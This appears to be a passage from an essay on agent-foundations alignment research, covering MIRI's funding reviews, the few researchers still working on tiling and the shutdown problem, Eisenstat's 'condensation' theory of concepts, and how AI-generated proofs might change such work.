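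Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its assessment, and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values when few others were writing about it. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's research.

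Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records the next grant, which was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", but on balance its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. The new review was good evidence that the earlier verdict on quality had been too harsh or premature, but it did much less to answer the doubts about relevance.

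In 2017, after spending about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, Dewey put the chance that it would prove very helpful at around 10%, given the other alignment research he expected people to do. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI was the nearest candidate. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker kind of usefulness. He also took AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the agenda, though he didn't think such evidence was always decisive. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, for example, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

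### Who still works on these questions

In late 2024 Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He thought this was partly because of people's estimates of how soon very capable AI will arrive. Tiling theorems are a long way from giving practical advice that isn't obvious, so someone who expects such AI within a few years has good reason to work on something else. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI's funding used to lead to publications on alignment research, but has more recently led to work on technical governance and a book for the public.

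The field is small but still active. In 2025, Demski found new collaborators, including Hsia and Rapoport, and grants to support his work through 2026. Kosoy and Appel have continued working on infra-Bayesianism. Hutter, Wyeth, Meulemans and their colleagues published new results on agents in 2025, and Thornley published further work on the shutdown problem in 2026. These researchers don't share an agenda, and several would probably reject MIRI's original one.

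### Condensation

Demski's greatest hope for new concepts is a theory by Eisenstat, who also devised the troll bridge problem. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks. Each notebook has labels for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant label. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible. Suppose that fluid mechanics and population dynamics each need 30 pages of their own, and both need the same 20 pages on differential equations:

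| Arrangement | Pages for one question | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 80 | 80 |
| A complete notebook for each question | 50 | 100 |
| Separate notebooks for the two subjects and for differential equations | 50 | 80 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others whatever visitors ask, and it makes differential equations a separate concept. Ordinary compression would make the whole collection as short as possible, even if nobody could find anything in it. In Eisenstat's theory, an arrangement is better if it makes particular questions easier to answer. He proved that if two people organise the same information almost perfectly in this sense, their concepts must approximately match, so each can translate the other's.

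In the mathematical version, the notebooks are hidden variables and Shannon's entropy replaces the number of pages. For any set of questions, the pages fetched must hold at least as much information as the answers:

Σ H(each notebook fetched, given the more general ones) ≥ H(all the answers together)

The arrangement is perfect if the two sides are equal for every set of questions. In *A summary of Condensation*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) test this on 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones is perfect for the full set but does badly on most smaller sets, since even a question about the last point requires everything before it. A model with variables for the groups, the clusters and their shared shape does much better on small sets. It isn't quite perfect, because a single point shows only roughly where the centre of its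 cluster is.

The theory is relevant to Soares's problem of an agent that wants to make diamonds and then discovers that atoms have parts. If its old and new models both organised the world well, they might contain matching concepts of diamond, and the agent could transfer its goal from the old model to the new one. Demski hopes that concepts such as agency and corrigibility could also carry over between models in this way, and that a formal account of concepts might soon allow them to be defined.

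There are large gaps between the theorem and this hope. Demski points out that the theory ignores how much computation reasoning takes, so the clerks can reason for as long as they like. For some sets of data, no arrangement is even close to perfect. The theory also relies on visitors asking several questions at once. If they always asked one at a time, a separate notebook for each question would do just as well, and there would be no reason to prefer a shared notebook on differential equations. Condensation gives some support to both sides of the dispute about new mathematics, because it uses Shannon's 1948 measure of information for a purpose he didn't consider.

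### When proofs become cheap

In 2026 AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures in mathematics and computer science. Those conjectures already had exact statements, but most questions about agents don't. If proofs are becoming easier to produce, the harder part of this research may be deciding what to prove.

In an email that Soares included with his reply to the reviewers, Yudkowsky wrote that the benefit of this work comes mainly from posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open". He regarded a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still trying to make sense of a confusing subject. He expected the core of any technique usable in a real AI to take about three paragraphs to explain. His example of progress was Armstrong's proposal for an agent that is indifferent to being switched off. Yudkowsky said the original version completely failed to work, but it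 turned a vague worry into a problem that others could try to solve.

Demski has a similar view of tiling. Asked by a commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* what was holding the research back, he answered that people could treat some of his smaller goals as ordinary mathematical problems, but that new tiling theorems need new ideas and therefore philosophical skill. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) says he can prove theorems about when two sets of concepts match, but would like to know better where those theorems apply. His clearest example, in which the observations are sums of biased dice rolls, is rather artificial. He also notes that his central definition involves many somewhat arbitrary choices. The project on trust between logical inductors offers more direct evidence, because an AI model did much of the mathematics and human judgement remained the bottleneck.

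These are a few researchers' views of their own work, and only the last comes from a project that relied heavily on AI for its proofs. Proving theorems and choosing definitions are also less separate than these views suggest. Researchers often learn that a definition is wrong by proving something absurd from it, as Eisenstat did with the troll bridge. Someone with a fast and reliable prover could try twenty definitions of trust in a week and discard those with unacceptable consequences. A proof checker would also have caught gaps like those in the paper on unbounded delays.

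If proofs become easy to produce, we could also get many theorems that aren't worth having. A proof checker would have accepted Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's first theorem about UDT 1.0, which assumed the self-trust they wanted to explain. They were dissatisfied with it because they knew its purpose. That kind of judgement is hard to hand over to an AI when the theorem is meant to help people decide whether they can trust one.

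Progress should come soonest on questions that are already stated exactly, such as whether normalised joint AIXI can learn random environments and what the threshold in Critch's theorem is. An AI system could work on either question now.
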